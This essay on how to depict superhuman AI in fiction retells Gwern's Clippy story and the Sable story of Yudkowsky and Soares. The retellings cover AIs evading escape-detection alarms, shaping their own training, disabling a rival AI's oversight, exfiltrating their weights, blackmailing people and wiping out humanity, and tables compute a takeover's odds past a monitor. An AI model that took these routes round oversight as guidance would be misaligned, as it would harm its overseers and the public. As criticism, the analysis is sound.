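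The defender of the method then conceded that what a story is about depends partly on what the reader cares about. To someone who cares very much about intelligence, any story with a supergenius in it is largely about intelligence, and that reader will always feel cheated when the moves are missing. This is a serious problem for anyone writing about a superhuman AI, because such stories attract these readers. The chess analogy explains why they couldn't have predicted the moves, but not why they can't see them afterwards.

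The complaint about Azad is fair, but Banks's novel contains a better contest. Near the end, Gurgeh learns that the Culture sent him to help bring down the empire, whose rulers base their authority on the game, because an outsider's success would damage that authority. The reader also learns that the drone accompanying him is the same one that earlier trapped him into cheating and blackmailed him into making the journey. Banks showed these moves as they happened, but readers took them for something else and can now turn back and check.

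Banks stays vague about a game that nobody could have invented in full, but is specific about how the Culture manipulates one vain, bored man. A writer can treat an AI's work the same way. Readers will forgive a vague account of how the AI designed a new material if they can see exactly how it persuaded two rival companies to make the parts.

### Borrowing real moves

Kawabata could be specific about the play in *The Master of Go* because the moves came from a real match. In 1938 he covered the retirement match of Honinbo Shusai, the most revered Go player in Japan, for the newspapers, and he later turned it into the novel. The match lasted about six months, and Shusai's opponent, Kitani Minoru, appears in the book as Otake.

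The most dramatic of them is a sealed move. At the end of a session, the player whose turn it is secretly writes down the next move and puts it in an envelope, so that neither player can spend the break studying a known position. Otake seals a move that forces a reply away from the main fight. The Master suspects that Otake did it to gain days of extra thinking time, and feels that it has spoiled a work of art they were making together. Soon after, he makes the mistake that loses him the game.

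Readers can follow the Master's anger without knowing Go, and Go players can also study the position and decide whether he was being reasonable. Kawabata didn't have to play as well as either man to write for both kinds of reader. Working from the game record also protects an author from mistakes like Mr. Humman's Ethiopian opening.

An author can now borrow moves from machines too. The last part of Benjamín Labatut's novel *The MANIAC* (2023) retells the five games of Go that the champion Lee Sedol played in 2016 against Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which won four. In places Labatut closely follows Greg Kohs's documentary *AlphaGo* (2017), including its suspense. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move so unusual that professional commentators wondered whether it was a mistake, but it turned out to be one of the strongest of the match. Labatut could describe that move without having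 to invent it, which Vinge's Law would have prevented.

A writer can assemble an AI's campaign from records of smaller events, such as company takeovers, frauds and wartime deceptions, since there is no record of a mind defeating humanity. In 1943, for instance, British intelligence dressed a corpse as an officer, gave it false letters and left it in the sea off Spain to mislead the Germans about where the Allies would land. An AI could similarly put false plans on a laptop and have it left where its opponents would find it.

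If the AI uses a famous human trick, readers may recognise it and wonder why nobody in the story does. The trick also shows only that the AI is as clever as the person who thought of it. It can still work well as one step of a plan, particularly if the AI carries out fifty such steps in the same week.

### Making the most of your own ideas

Authors who can't find a suitable move to borrow have to invent one. Yudkowsky gave advice on this in a series of Tumblr posts, which katydee (2014) recommended to LessWrong in *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* soon after he finished them. Some writers of clever characters don't need a system. Wildbow, the author of the web serial *Worm*, responded to the guide with "I dunno, I just do what feels natural," according to the only commenter on katydee's post.

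Arbital lists three tricks from the guide that let an author cheat Vinge's Law a little. One is to plant whatever the character will need in earlier chapters. The character then appears to improvise a solution to a problem the author knew about all along. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry works out how to transform only part of an object, which other wizards think impossible. Much later, this skill saves his life when armed enemies surround him.

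The same technique would help the author who had an AI buy a bankrupt sardine cannery before deciding why the AI wanted it. If the AI needs a cold store beside a railway line in chapter twenty, the author can go back to chapter five and put one behind the cannery. Readers will then think the AI had planned for this when it bought the cannery.

An author can also choose only puzzles that the character can solve. For example, a writer who used to work in a port and knows how customs officers decide which containers to open should have the AI smuggle something through a port. The AI will seem just as able to handle an airport or a mountain border, though the author never makes it try.

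Someone in the *Buffy* discussion independently came up with a similar method. The writer decides which situations will arise, researches the best strategies for each, and has the character produce them instantly and without warning. When the character fails, she should notice before the reader does and change her approach. Someone who replied called this weak superintelligence and thought it covered most of what Yudkowsky had done with Harry and his teacher Professor Quirrell.

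The remaining trick is for the author to declare that a plan that looks good works. In a story, an AI might send a shipping magnate an anonymous letter containing one true fact about his business partner, and the magnate sells his shares by evening. A real magnate might be on holiday, show the letter to his lawyer, or already know the fact. Real plans fail for dull reasons like these far more often than fictional ones do.

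The multi-step plan is the easiest device to abuse. If each step has a 90% chance of working, a twenty-step plan has about a 12% chance of success, and a five-step plan has about 59%. Readers notice when an AI relies on a long series of strangers reacting exactly as it hoped, even though they don't usually do this calculation. A shorter plan is more believable, and so is one that can survive a failed step.

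Yudkowsky claims only "a limited violation of Vinge's Law" for the three artifices together. He says an author can sometimes get more intelligence out of a character than the work that went in, but "You cannot get something for nothing." He blames Hollywood's unconvincing geniuses on writers who try to do no thinking at all. This seems right, because none of the artifices produces an idea. The cold store has to be useful, the ex-port worker has to know a way past customs, and the letter to the magnate has to look like a good plan before the author can declare it a success.

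### Thinking faster and thinking better

Authors also have the advantage of time. Arbital describes superhuman speed as easier to depict than superhuman depth because, as Niven remarked, a writer's months of work can pass for a character's seconds of thought. Suppose an AI telephones 40 officials at once and tells each the one thing most likely to keep them at home that day. The author can spend a week on each of the three calls that appear in the book and leave readers to imagine the other 37.

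In the 2013 thread that daenerys started, RomeoStevens also recommended taking unlimited time and getting help from several people. Others proposed giving characters discoveries and techniques that the author knew only from books.

Some commenters doubted that extra time could take an author very far. One of them, benelliott, pointed out that an intelligent character will sooner or later think about something for more than an instant, and the author may then need years to keep up. Larks made a point like Vinge's about the sped-up dog: "It's going to take a very long time for Chimpanzees to write *Hamlet*." RomeoStevens agreed that the method works only for characters "a single level above yours".

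Yudkowsky seems to have met this limit in his own novel. He made Harry, Quirrell and Draco Malfoy much cleverer than they are in Rowling's books, but not Hermione. According to wedrifid, he had said that if he improved her as much as the others, she would be too intelligent for him to write. If an author can't write a character that intelligent, they also can't show every thought of a superhuman AI, and will have to choose which ones to include.

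### Narrating from inside the superior mind

Ted Chiang seems to try to hide nothing in his story "Understand" (1991). Its narrator, Leon Greco, suffers severe brain damage when he nearly drowns under ice. Doctors give him an experimental hormone that regrows his brain cells, and he recovers fully, then keeps improving. He outwits his doctors and the CIA, which wants to use him, and takes more of the hormone.

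Chiang makes Leon's intelligence believable by starting at the reader's level. Leon first gains a better memory and faster reading, which anyone can imagine having. Then he sees patterns in whole fields of knowledge, and later he learns to observe and adjust his own mind. Each step goes only a little beyond the previous one, so readers have no obvious point at which to stop believing in him.

But as Leon grows cleverer, Chiang shows less of what he thinks. Leon decides that ordinary language is inadequate and starts to design a better one. Chiang describes what this language can do without writing any of it. At the end, Leon faces Reynolds, another patient who has had the hormone. Leon wants to understand everything for its own sake, while Reynolds wants to save the world and considers Leon a danger to his plans. Reynolds attacks by speaking a single word, which sets off a reaction among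 memories he had planted in Leon's mind earlier. Leon works out how the attack operates, and understanding it kills him.

The reader learns that Reynolds prepared a trap in advance and that a word triggered it, but not enough to reconstruct the trap. So even with a superhuman narrator, Chiang describes the decisive contest much as Banks describes Azad, by giving the strategy and leaving out the moves. It works better here because Chiang has spent the whole story establishing the abilities of Leon, who loses, so readers can be impressed that the trap caught him without understanding how it worked.

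An AI narrator would be harder to write than Leon because it has no accident and recovery for readers to follow, so its author would have to invent a starting point that a human can recognise. Narration from the inside also loses some fear, because readers who know what the AI wants and what it will do next have less to dread than the investigators it is fooling. But it conveys better than any other method how little people matter to a mind like this. Leon, for example, treats the CIA as a minor inconvenience.

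### Making humans the superior side

In "That Alien Message" (2008), Yudkowsky avoided the problem by making humans the smarter side, on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night some stars begin to change in brightness, one at a time, and astronomers realise that the light was timed to reach Earth in sequence. The sequence is a message, and people gradually learn that their universe is a simulation run by beings in a larger world where time passes far more slowly.

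From a few pictures, humanity works out much of the physics of the larger world, with generations to think about each picture before the next arrives. People realise it would be safer to hide their intelligence from the beings outside. Eventually they reach the outside world's equivalent of the internet and persuade someone there to mix some proteins, which gives them microscopic machines beyond the simulation. By then only a few days have passed outside, and humanity's creators never suspect anything.

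This is Vinge's captive in the locked house again, with the reader as the captive. A reader who thinks humans could easily keep an AI under control has to explain why these slow creatures failed to control us. Readers often start looking for ways out and hoping the humans won't give themselves away, so they do some of the AI's planning for it. The story can also meet the requirements of rationalist fiction, because attentive readers can follow the winners' reasoning even though the losers can't.

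It does this by making the contest easier to write. Yudkowsky's humans are very bright, very numerous and extremely fast, but they think the way people do. In Vinge's terms they are weakly superhuman, so a sceptic could accept everything in the story and still doubt that an AI would have ideas no human could. The losers are also barely characters. Yudkowsky makes it easy to understand why they lost but doesn't show what losing was like for them, as a novel about humanity's defeat would presumably have to.

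### Which option suits which story

Most longer stories will need more than one of these methods. A novel could keep the AI offstage while it gains strength, show one invented plan in full when investigators uncover it, and only outline the last phase. Showing one plan in full gives readers a reason to believe in the plans they don't see. The author should decide early which part of the AI's work readers will be able to check, because that is the part to spend months thinking through.

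| What readers see | Suits a story about | What the author has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's effects | Survivors, or people far from the struggle | Events that an accident could not explain |
| The strategy without the moves | The people in a contest, more than the contest itself | An insight that readers can follow without knowing the rules |
| Moves borrowed from real experts | A contest in a field with good records | Accurate details, and a trick the characters wouldn't recognise |
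| Moves the author invented | An investigation or a battle of wits | At least one good plan, and earlier chapters that prepare for it |
| The superior mind's own thoughts | A mind growing beyond other people | A narrator who starts near the reader's level |
| Humans outwitting slower minds | Why the jailers might lose | Reasoning that readers can follow, and a reason the jailers can't |

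## Showing every step: Gwern's story of an AI takeover

Gwern's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* tries to show the AI's whole campaign, the opposite of what Vinge advised. The story first appeared in 2022 as a reply in a LessWrong discussion. It describes a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from ordinary to overwhelming ability within days. Gwern's main restriction was to use only types of neural network and effects of scaling that researchers already knew about. The title refers to Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that used to interrupt Microsoft Office users with offers of help. The name also suits the hypothetical AI, much discussed on LessWrong, that turns the whole world into paperclips.

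Nine headings mark the time, from "1 Second" to "1 Century". Most of the text comes under "1 Week", which Gwern divides into days. The last three headings, for a year, a decade and a century, have nothing under them because no humans are left by then.

The main human character is a researcher at MoogleBook, a blend of Google and Facebook. He starts the fatal experiment only because a reviewer of his paper wants error bars. He goes out drinking, wakes in the night worrying that he has got a setting wrong, and falls asleep again. After that he appears mostly in bracketed asides of a few sentences each, which show what it is like to lose to an opponent you don't know you have. A hacker makes his cryptocurrency worthless, a conference accepts one of his papers, and he means to look into some loose ends but gets into an argument on social media about whether the United States should intervene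 in Portugal. The reader knows that the hacker is his own program, and can guess that it is also keeping the argument going, but he never finds out.

### The plot

The researcher's program, HQU, learns by practising on a huge range of tasks. The training run is small enough that he doesn't have to report it under an international agreement on dangerous AI. Overnight, partly through luck, HQU becomes far more capable than anyone would expect of a program its size. It realises that it is a program in training and that other software decides its reward. Then it reads an old web page about a treacherous AI named Clippy. HQU thinks there is a tiny chance that it is Clippy, and works out that Clippy could get enormous rewards by seizing the computers that assign them and making sure nobody could ever switch them off. Each time HQU acts on the idea that it is Clippy, it becomes more confident that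 this is true. Gwern gradually stops calling it HQU and calls it Clippy, which one reader found "delightfully chilling".

Clippy escapes through a badly written website and then makes what the narrator calls the biggest mistake of its life. It doesn't know whether anyone has noticed. If nobody has, hiding for years would be safest, but if someone has, it needs to move at once. It decides to hurry, although the researcher is still asleep. Readers of such stories often ask why the AI doesn't wait until it can't lose, and Gwern gives Clippy a believable reason.

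Clippy forges coins in a new cryptocurrency and uses the proceeds to rent computers. With the extra computing power, it finds a flaw that gives it access to about a billion devices. It then sets out to ruin people's ability to cooperate. It starts quarrels among the security experts studying it, forges posts that get people fired, blackmails others, and gives everyone who spends enough time online a personal ideology. Meanwhile, it trains a much more capable successor, Clippy2. When the authorities finally shut down large parts of the internet, they hurt law-abiding companies more than they hurt Clippy. Within a month, Clippy has no human opposition left.

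### Where the detail runs out

Gwern measures Clippy's early progress in Elo points. The narrator's rule of thumb is that ten times as much computing power adds about 200 points, which would turn an even contest into one that Clippy wins 75% of the time (76% by the Elo formula). The hundredfold increase that Clippy has just bought would therefore add 400 points, for a win rate of 91%. Once Clippy has spread to a billion devices, the increase is more than ten thousandfold. The same rule would give 800 points, for a win rate of 99%, but the narrator says that Elo points are no longer meaningful.

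The steps become vague a little later. Gwern explains the theft of the money in some detail, including why the flaw existed and how quickly the traders noticed. The story covers Wednesday in only a few sentences. Thursday ends with humanity crashing offline as Clippy2 comes online. A paragraph on the second Friday describes swarms of microscopic machines that devour people, but doesn't explain how Clippy2 had them made. Under "1 Month", Clippy2 "already knows what needs to be done, and does it".

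Vinge's Law would predict this. The first Clippy steals, impersonates and blackmails as human criminals do, but faster and in many more places at once, so Gwern could take its methods from news reports and research papers. Clippy2 equals or exceeds the best human minds at nearly everything, so Gwern had no records to borrow from and switched to summary.

Gwern's ingenious summary lists things people are supposed to do and often don't, rather than describing what Clippy2 does. The list starts with eating properly and brushing their teeth, moves on to not plugging in memory sticks they find in car parks, and eventually reaches nuclear weapons with the password 00000000 and bombers that nearly took off because of a bear. Readers who have skipped the dentist will recognize their own lapses before they reach the nuclear weapons. The list makes humanity seem to have lost through its own mistakes,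 which are often all that players notice when they lose to Leela at odds.

Many readers didn't understand what had happened. When someone asked for a summary, the commenter PoignardAzur wrote that Clippy kills everyone with nanomachines. Elsewhere in the discussion, Gwern told PoignardAzur that they had forgotten the nuclear war and the artificial plagues, and added, "People keep missing that." The list in the story only implies a war. A long mock-scholarly paragraph follows, in which Gwern writes that Clippy2 doesn't really plan but only "fake-plans", and that only the deaths are real. One reader couldn't tell whether Gwern meant this seriously, but it was a joke at the expense of people who say machines can't truly think. An author can leave the method of an attack to the reader's imagination, but should probably state plainly that the attack happened.

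Other readers objected to the gap itself. One had always doubted that an AI could get from controlling the internet to controlling the physical world, because new machines need factories and factories need workers, and complained that Gwern had glossed over that part. PoignardAzur doubted that Clippy could replace the world's mines, pipelines and power stations with the few robots it could build in days. Gwern answered that running computers alone takes far less electricity than running a civilisation as well, and that Clippy would have plenty of time. PoignardAzur then accepted that Clippy could kill everyone, given the story's assumptions, but still doubted that it could survive afterwards, since it would have to mine, refine, generate power and repair its own computers with whatever robots already existed. PoignardAzur raises a good question for any author of such a story, because an AI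 that depends on people for spare parts has a strong reason to keep some of them alive.

### Outclassed first, outgunned later

When Clippy escapes, only one copy of it is running, very slowly, on a stolen machine, so it can't outgun anyone. It isn't clearly outclassing anyone either, because nobody is trying to stop it. The researcher is in bed, and the alarms don't go off because MoogleBook routinely handles such enormous files that a 50-terabyte transfer is too small to notice. A sceptical reader could blame the escape on negligence, as in Clarke's "Superiority", and conclude that a more careful company would have been safe.

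The theft is a better contest, because the people who lose it are competent. The cryptocurrency's designers had deliberately hidden the flaw so that they could rob their own customers, but Clippy exploits it first. Though the traders work out what has happened remarkably quickly for humans, by then Clippy has already converted the money.

In Gwern's best scene of humans being outclassed, a national laboratory has carefully built another AI, LevAIthan, from many weaker parts that can communicate only in words or code that people can read, so that it can't plot in secret. This makes it safe but slow, and it takes most of a day to recognise the danger and tell its supervisors to "push the big red button now, you monkeys". They don't have the authority to push it, and they reasonably suspect a false alarm, so they run LevAIthan again to check. Meanwhile, Clippy has been studying its rival. It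 uses hoax threats, lawsuits and hijacked drones to set off the laboratory's emergency system, which permanently disconnects LevAIthan.

Clippy wins because it has understood its opponents' precautions. Each precaution was sensible, and a reader running the laboratory might well have chosen all of them. Clippy also has far more computing power than LevAIthan by this point, and the drones are weapons of a sort, but the scene doesn't depend on either.

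By the second Friday, Clippy has done about 90% of all the computing that has ever gone into the largest AI training runs. A thousand copies of Clippy2, a nuclear war and swarms of tiny machines follow, so humanity is now outgunned as well. Humanity was still outclassed overall, because Clippy gained this advantage through its own choices, but readers who mainly remember the last few pages will remember an army. At the very end, Clippy2 launches the remaining missiles because of what might be out among the stars, not to attack people, since it can't be completely sure that the rest of the universe is empty.

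### Had rivals already taken every opportunity?

One critic, worried that people were using the story to support their fear of AI, argued on LessWrong that nearly every step in it was impossible. The critic mainly complained that Gwern had imagined a world with only one capable actor. If a general-purpose AI could find flaws in software, thousands of programs built for that purpose would have found them years earlier. Criminals would already control the vulnerable devices, or the owners would have repaired them. Nobody would have left billions of dollars for Clippy to steal. If anyone could control minds over the internet, the world's largest companies would be doing it, and people would have learned to protect themselves.

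Commenters who knew more about computer security disagreed strongly. One pointed out that a legal industry finds flaws and sells them to governments, which keep them secret to use them, so the flaws go unfixed. Defence is also harder than attack. Someone who can find a flaw can't necessarily fix it as cheaply, and the defenders may not have the best AI or may not want to pay for it. The critic had also doubted that Clippy could pass the identity checks on large purchases of computing power, which may involve meetings in person. Another commenter replied that an AI could hire people to attend the meetings, but agreed that it was odd for one engineer's experiment to overtake every specialised program, and thought something about the story's regulations would have to explain it.

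The critic's question applies to any heist story. If the vault is so easy to rob, why is anything left in it? Gwern's answer for the cryptocurrency is that the designers were saving the flaw for themselves. He hardly answers it for the billion devices, where the narrator says only that humans wrote the software, so it must be full of bugs.

This has turned out to be a reasonable assumption. According to *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, in 2025 the AI company XBOW reported more than 1,000 new flaws in a few months, and seven teams in a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA found 54 in four hours of computing. These were the purpose-built rivals that the critic had predicted, and there were still many flaws left for them to find. *The primary sources of near term cybersecurity risk* mentions that AI systems have recently been finding bugs that had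 been in well-known open-source programs since the 1990s.

The closest match to the story involves Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides its users' transactions. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, disclosed a flaw that would have let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins without detection. The flaw had been there since May 2022, the year Gwern's story appeared, and many of the world's best cryptographers had missed it. Hornby found it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 one day after the model's release, and wrote a program that produced counterfeit coins on a private test network.

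But a group that supports Zcash had hired Hornby to find such flaws before criminals did, and developers fixed this one within days. The news alone halved the price of the coins, so a real Clippy would have had to sell its forgeries before anyone heard about them. Eli Ben-Sasson, who helped create Zcash, said in Bloomberg's *Crypto Token’s 50% Wipeout Shows Magnitude of AI-Hacking Threat* that the project had been lucky and that criminals would sometimes find such flaws first.

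AI has also found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check the attack on HAWK by running the code for a few hours and seeing whether it forges signatures. A novelist could likewise have an expert confirm an AI's discovery in an afternoon, even though the expert had no chance of making it.

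Clippy's escape now looks less far-fetched too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, which may also be true of the researcher in Gwern's story.

So the critic was wrong to think that the opportunities had all gone, but right that an AI would have competitors. In an August 2026 letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies said that AI was helping defenders repair weaknesses that had "accumulated for years". *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) forecasts more danger in the short term and an eventual advantage for defenders who use AI. Gwern gives Clippy one serious AI opponent. A writer setting the same story in 2026 would need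 many, and would have to show Clippy reaching the flaws before they do.

### Letting readers find the sources afterwards

Gwern linked phrases throughout the story to research papers and other sources. The links impressed some readers, including one who felt "mild existential terror" at their number. Another called them a Gish gallop, the debating trick of making so many bad arguments that an opponent can't answer them all. Others thought this unfair, because a Gish gallop consists of separate arguments for the same conclusion, whereas Gwern was supporting the successive steps of one argument. One of them suggested it would have been fairer to check the first three links and report what was wrong with them. Someone objected to a link to a paper on the game-playing program MuZero, which led to a long technical disagreement about what the paper showed.

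Gwern wanted readers to dismiss the technical language as invented on a first reading, then discover the links, go back, and find that much of it was real. Gwern asked whether to print the story twice, first without links and then with them. One reader guessed that ten people would skim it for every one who read it twice. Gwern decided to hide the links until the reader reaches the end of the page, when they all appear. At least one reader reported using the page as intended.

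The order matters because links interrupt a story and make readers argue with each sentence before they know where the story is going. A novelist can get a similar effect with an afterword listing the events that really happened. It should be short and start with the most surprising ones, since few readers will go back and check the rest.

But citing papers doesn't guarantee that readers will understand the machine. One reader who already knew many of the papers, and took them seriously, still couldn't work out how HQU was supposed to be built. The reader couldn't tell whether it kept its picture of the world from one task to the next or started again each time, or why slightly simpler programs hadn't already taken over if computers in the story could run so many attempts. The papers show that various parts exist, but the plot needs those parts to work together, and this reader couldn't see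 how they did. Before publishing, an author could check for this problem, which more references won't fix, by asking a specialist to describe the machine back to them.

The most damaging complaint was about how Clippy forges its coins. It exploits an error in floating-point arithmetic, the approximate way computers usually handle fractions. A commenter who worked on this kind of cryptography said that nobody used floating-point numbers there, because they would make it hopelessly slow. The commenter asked why anyone should trust the parts about neural networks if Gwern hadn't asked an expert about cryptography. Gwern replied that cryptocurrency developers make equally foolish mistakes all the time, and that strange, inefficient code can be a cover for fraud.

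The flaw in Zcash had nothing to do with floating-point numbers, so the commenter's doubts about the bug were reasonable, but Gwern was right that such a theft was possible. If Gwern had left out the floating-point detail, most readers would not have noticed, and the expert would have had less reason to distrust the rest. But Gwern could be proved right about the theft only because the story described a particular crime. The train crashes in *Turn Left to Eden* could have had almost any cause, so they can't be confirmed in the same way. The safest course for a writer who isn't an expert is probably to be exact about what the AI gains and why nobody had already taken it, and to name the precise fault only after someone in the field has checked it.

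## Offering several routes to one ending: the Sable story

An author with no specialist to check the details can avoid relying on any one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, three chapters of fiction in which an AI named Sable wipes out humanity. At several turning points, the narrator lists a few things Sable could do, says that one of them works, and moves on. Gwern gave Clippy one bug to exploit, and a reader who knew cryptography objected to it. Sable also needs resources early on, but it might get them by stealing cryptocurrency, defrauding a bank or blackmailing someone, so an expert who rules out one of these still has to deal with the others.

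### What happens in the story

Sable belongs to Galvanic, a fictional company. Unlike earlier AIs, it remembers what it learns, thinks better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words. One evening Galvanic sets it to work on hard mathematics problems, using 200,000 processors for 16 hours. Sable assigns about 13,000 parallel trains of thought to the mathematics and uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve its own thinking. SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes that night in full.

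Galvanic has trained alarms to go off if Sable starts thinking about escape. After an hour, though, Sable thinks so differently that the alarms miss the dangerous thoughts. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to alarms that react to talk of gods throwing lightning but not to talk of electricity. Sable has no internet connection, but it knows Galvanic will train it further in the morning, strengthening whatever thoughts helped solve the problems. So it repeats certain thoughts as it works, and the training builds them into every later copy. The engineers are pleased with the night's results and release Sable to corporate customers a few days later.

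The copies find one another, steal the file that holds Sable's mind, and set up a version that nobody is watching. Over the next few months Sable gains money, devoted human friends and access to laboratories, and sabotages rival AI projects. It can't kill everyone yet because it needs people to keep its computers running. It also doesn't dare to build a cleverer successor, which might not want the same things. So it spreads a disease that seems like a slight cold and causes cancer a month later. People need Sable's help to design treatments, so they give it every processor they have, and robots take over the work of those who die. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own mind well enough to improve it safely, and soon it no longer needs people.

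The disease is a weapon, but people's response to it shows them being outclassed. Everyone who gives Sable more computing power is trying to save lives, and most readers would do the same.

### Listing the options

The reader never learns whether Sable gets its own file out of Galvanic by using corporate spies, exploiting flaws in the company's software, or hiding the data in legitimate transfers. It acquires 2,000 processors through some combination of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverting computing capacity from its proper users. To get access to laboratories, it tries all its options at once, including bribing researchers and promoting laboratory robots. The extinction at the end also has several possible causes. The narrator thinks Sable would probably kill people on purpose, but that the heat from its power plants or the loss of sunlight to its solar collectors would kill them anyway.

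This technique makes it much easier to write within Vinge's Law. Writers need only three or four ordinary moves that a competent criminal could think of, not the one brilliant move that a superhuman mind would make, and the list suggests that the opponent has others. In an online note, *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they kept trying to convey "just how many options an escaped AI would have".

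But a list of three ways a theft could have happened has no guard to fool and no moment when the reader thinks the theft might fail. Lists therefore suit steps that readers already expect, such as an AI stealing money, while surprising steps are better narrated. The book narrates the disease's escape. A security monitor gets distracted, some neighbours play the bagpipes because an AI cult has dared them to, and an infected researcher blames his symptoms on stress. An investigator would probably call this bad luck, but the reader has just watched Sable gather followers and will suspect that it helped cause some of these events.

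### "More plausible, and thus less realistic"

Yudkowsky and Soares present the ending of the Sable story as a prediction, but not the plot that leads to it. In *Resources for Part II*, they write that the outcome is often "more predictable than the pathway", since very different routes can end in the same place. They make the same point with a chess engine in the book's coda. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call Sable's exact final inventions speculative but think it much easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics.

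*Why did you pick this setup?* calls the Sable story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", meaning that readers will find each event easier to believe but the story is less like how things really happen. It predicts that the real future will be full of strange, messy details that would make readers stop believing. It gives the example of travelling back to 1925 to describe the modern world's big problems, including social media and obesity. An accurate account would sound like bad fiction to people who had mostly never driven a car or seen a refrigerator.

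A more recent example from Yudkowsky and Soares is Elon Musk's company xAI, which released a pornographic anime companion and won a contract with the US Department of Defense at about the time its chatbot was calling itself Hitler. They think nobody would have believed this if they had written it about Galvanic.

They slowed the story down for the same reason. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the start of the first chapter to the last chapter. They consider this entirely possible, and compare it to the morning in August 1945 when the world learned that an atomic bomb existed. But they thought going so fast would feel less plausible. It would also have removed the middle chapter, where readers see people being outclassed.

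Galvanic is another compromise. The book's website has notes called *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* and *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, so Yudkowsky and Soares must have expected complaints in both directions. They believe that real companies would blunder sooner and more stupidly, but they made Galvanic more cautious because readers might otherwise think Sable won "only because we were being cynical about AI companies". This was the right choice for a story about being outclassed, because a reckless Galvanic would have left readers with the same excuse as the commanders in Clarke's "Superiority".

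However, believable details can make a story seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, even though its scenario had to be less likely because it also required an invasion. The invasion gave the break a cause, which made it easier to imagine. Sable's disease may persuade readers in the same way, so a sceptic can reasonably ask what the chances really are.

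### Counting steps and routes

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that each choice in their scenario may seem plausible alone, while the whole path quickly becomes very unlikely. If a route has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the chance that they all work is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

An AI with four such routes is in a much better position, as long as they are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

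1 − (1 − 0.35)^4 ≈ 0.82

The Sable story follows one route with several options at many of its steps, which is even better for the AI than having four complete routes. Suppose Sable has two independent options at each of ten steps, and each option has a 90% chance of working. A step fails only if both options fail, which happens 1% of the time, so the chance that all ten steps succeed is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Four separate ten-step routes would give Sable only an 82% chance, even with forty options instead of twenty. A novelist who wants an AI's victory to seem likely therefore gains more by adding a second option at each step than by adding whole alternative plots.

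All of this depends on the routes being independent. Suppose each of the four routes still has a 35% chance of success, but they all begin with the AI getting past the same monitor, which it has only a 40% chance of doing. Once past the monitor, the AI will almost certainly succeed by at least one route, but its overall chance of winning can't exceed 40%, even with a hundred routes. A shared step that is likely to work reduces the AI's chance of winning only a little.

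| The AI's position | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|
| One route of ten steps, each with a 90% chance | 35% |
| Four independent routes like this | 82% |
| Four routes that share one of their 90% steps | 77% |
| Four routes, each still with a 35% chance, that share a 40% step | 40% |

All of Sable's options for stealing the file require that the alarms failed during the night at Galvanic and that the morning's training worked as Sable intended. If an engineer had looked at the logs and postponed the training, the corporate spies would have had nothing to do.

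Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Galvanic isn't the only company, and that if three responsible companies hold back, a fourth, less responsible one can still build a superintelligence. If four companies each train such an AI and each AI has a 40% chance of getting past its monitor, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. But the companies aren't independent either, because one that caught its AI planning to escape might frighten the others, or a government, into stopping. The argument is stronger if nobody hears about the near misses, so a writer could have Galvanic's rivals keep theirs secret.

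A failed attempt can also spoil the remaining options. A researcher who reports a bribe may start an investigation that uncovers the hacking. Sable's long lists of options depend on its failures going unnoticed or being too rare to matter.

### Does "one of them works" do too much?

The 90% figure is only an illustration, and a reader could reasonably give some of Sable's options a 5% chance. Four independent options at 5% each give Sable only a 19% chance of getting past that step. The narrator declares that one of them works, but gives the reader no reason to prefer 90% to 5%. Arbital allows authors to use this trick in moderation, and listing four sketchy plans can make it harder to notice.

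Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to answering this in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*. They imagine governments requiring laboratories to check every order for synthetic DNA, and a huge effort to secure the internet. They argue that a rogue superintelligence would then find another route. It might start a religion, or buy robots to build its own laboratory. They think it would most likely use a route that nobody can foresee today.

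The reply is reasonable if the AI is as capable as they say. It makes the particular items on the list unimportant, because the reader's confidence comes from Sable's ability to find new ones. But then the story has to show that ability, and a list of successes doesn't show it very well. It would help to show one option failing. If Galvanic caught the hidden file transfer and thought it had won, but a spy carried the file out of the building that evening, readers would see the second option work and be more willing to believe in a third.

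### Whether the story favours Sable

In his review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objected most strongly to the step that all of Sable's options share. Sable becomes dangerous because of "parallel scaling", a fictional technique that makes it more intelligent when it runs on more machines. Alexander called this possible but unjustified, and a deus ex machina. The technique turns a world in which many AIs improve gradually over years into one in which a single AI becomes dangerous overnight. If the authors think the technique is likely, he argued, this is their main disagreement with other people who worry about AI, and they should have defended it. If they don't, he asked, why did they include it "besides to rig the game in their favor"?

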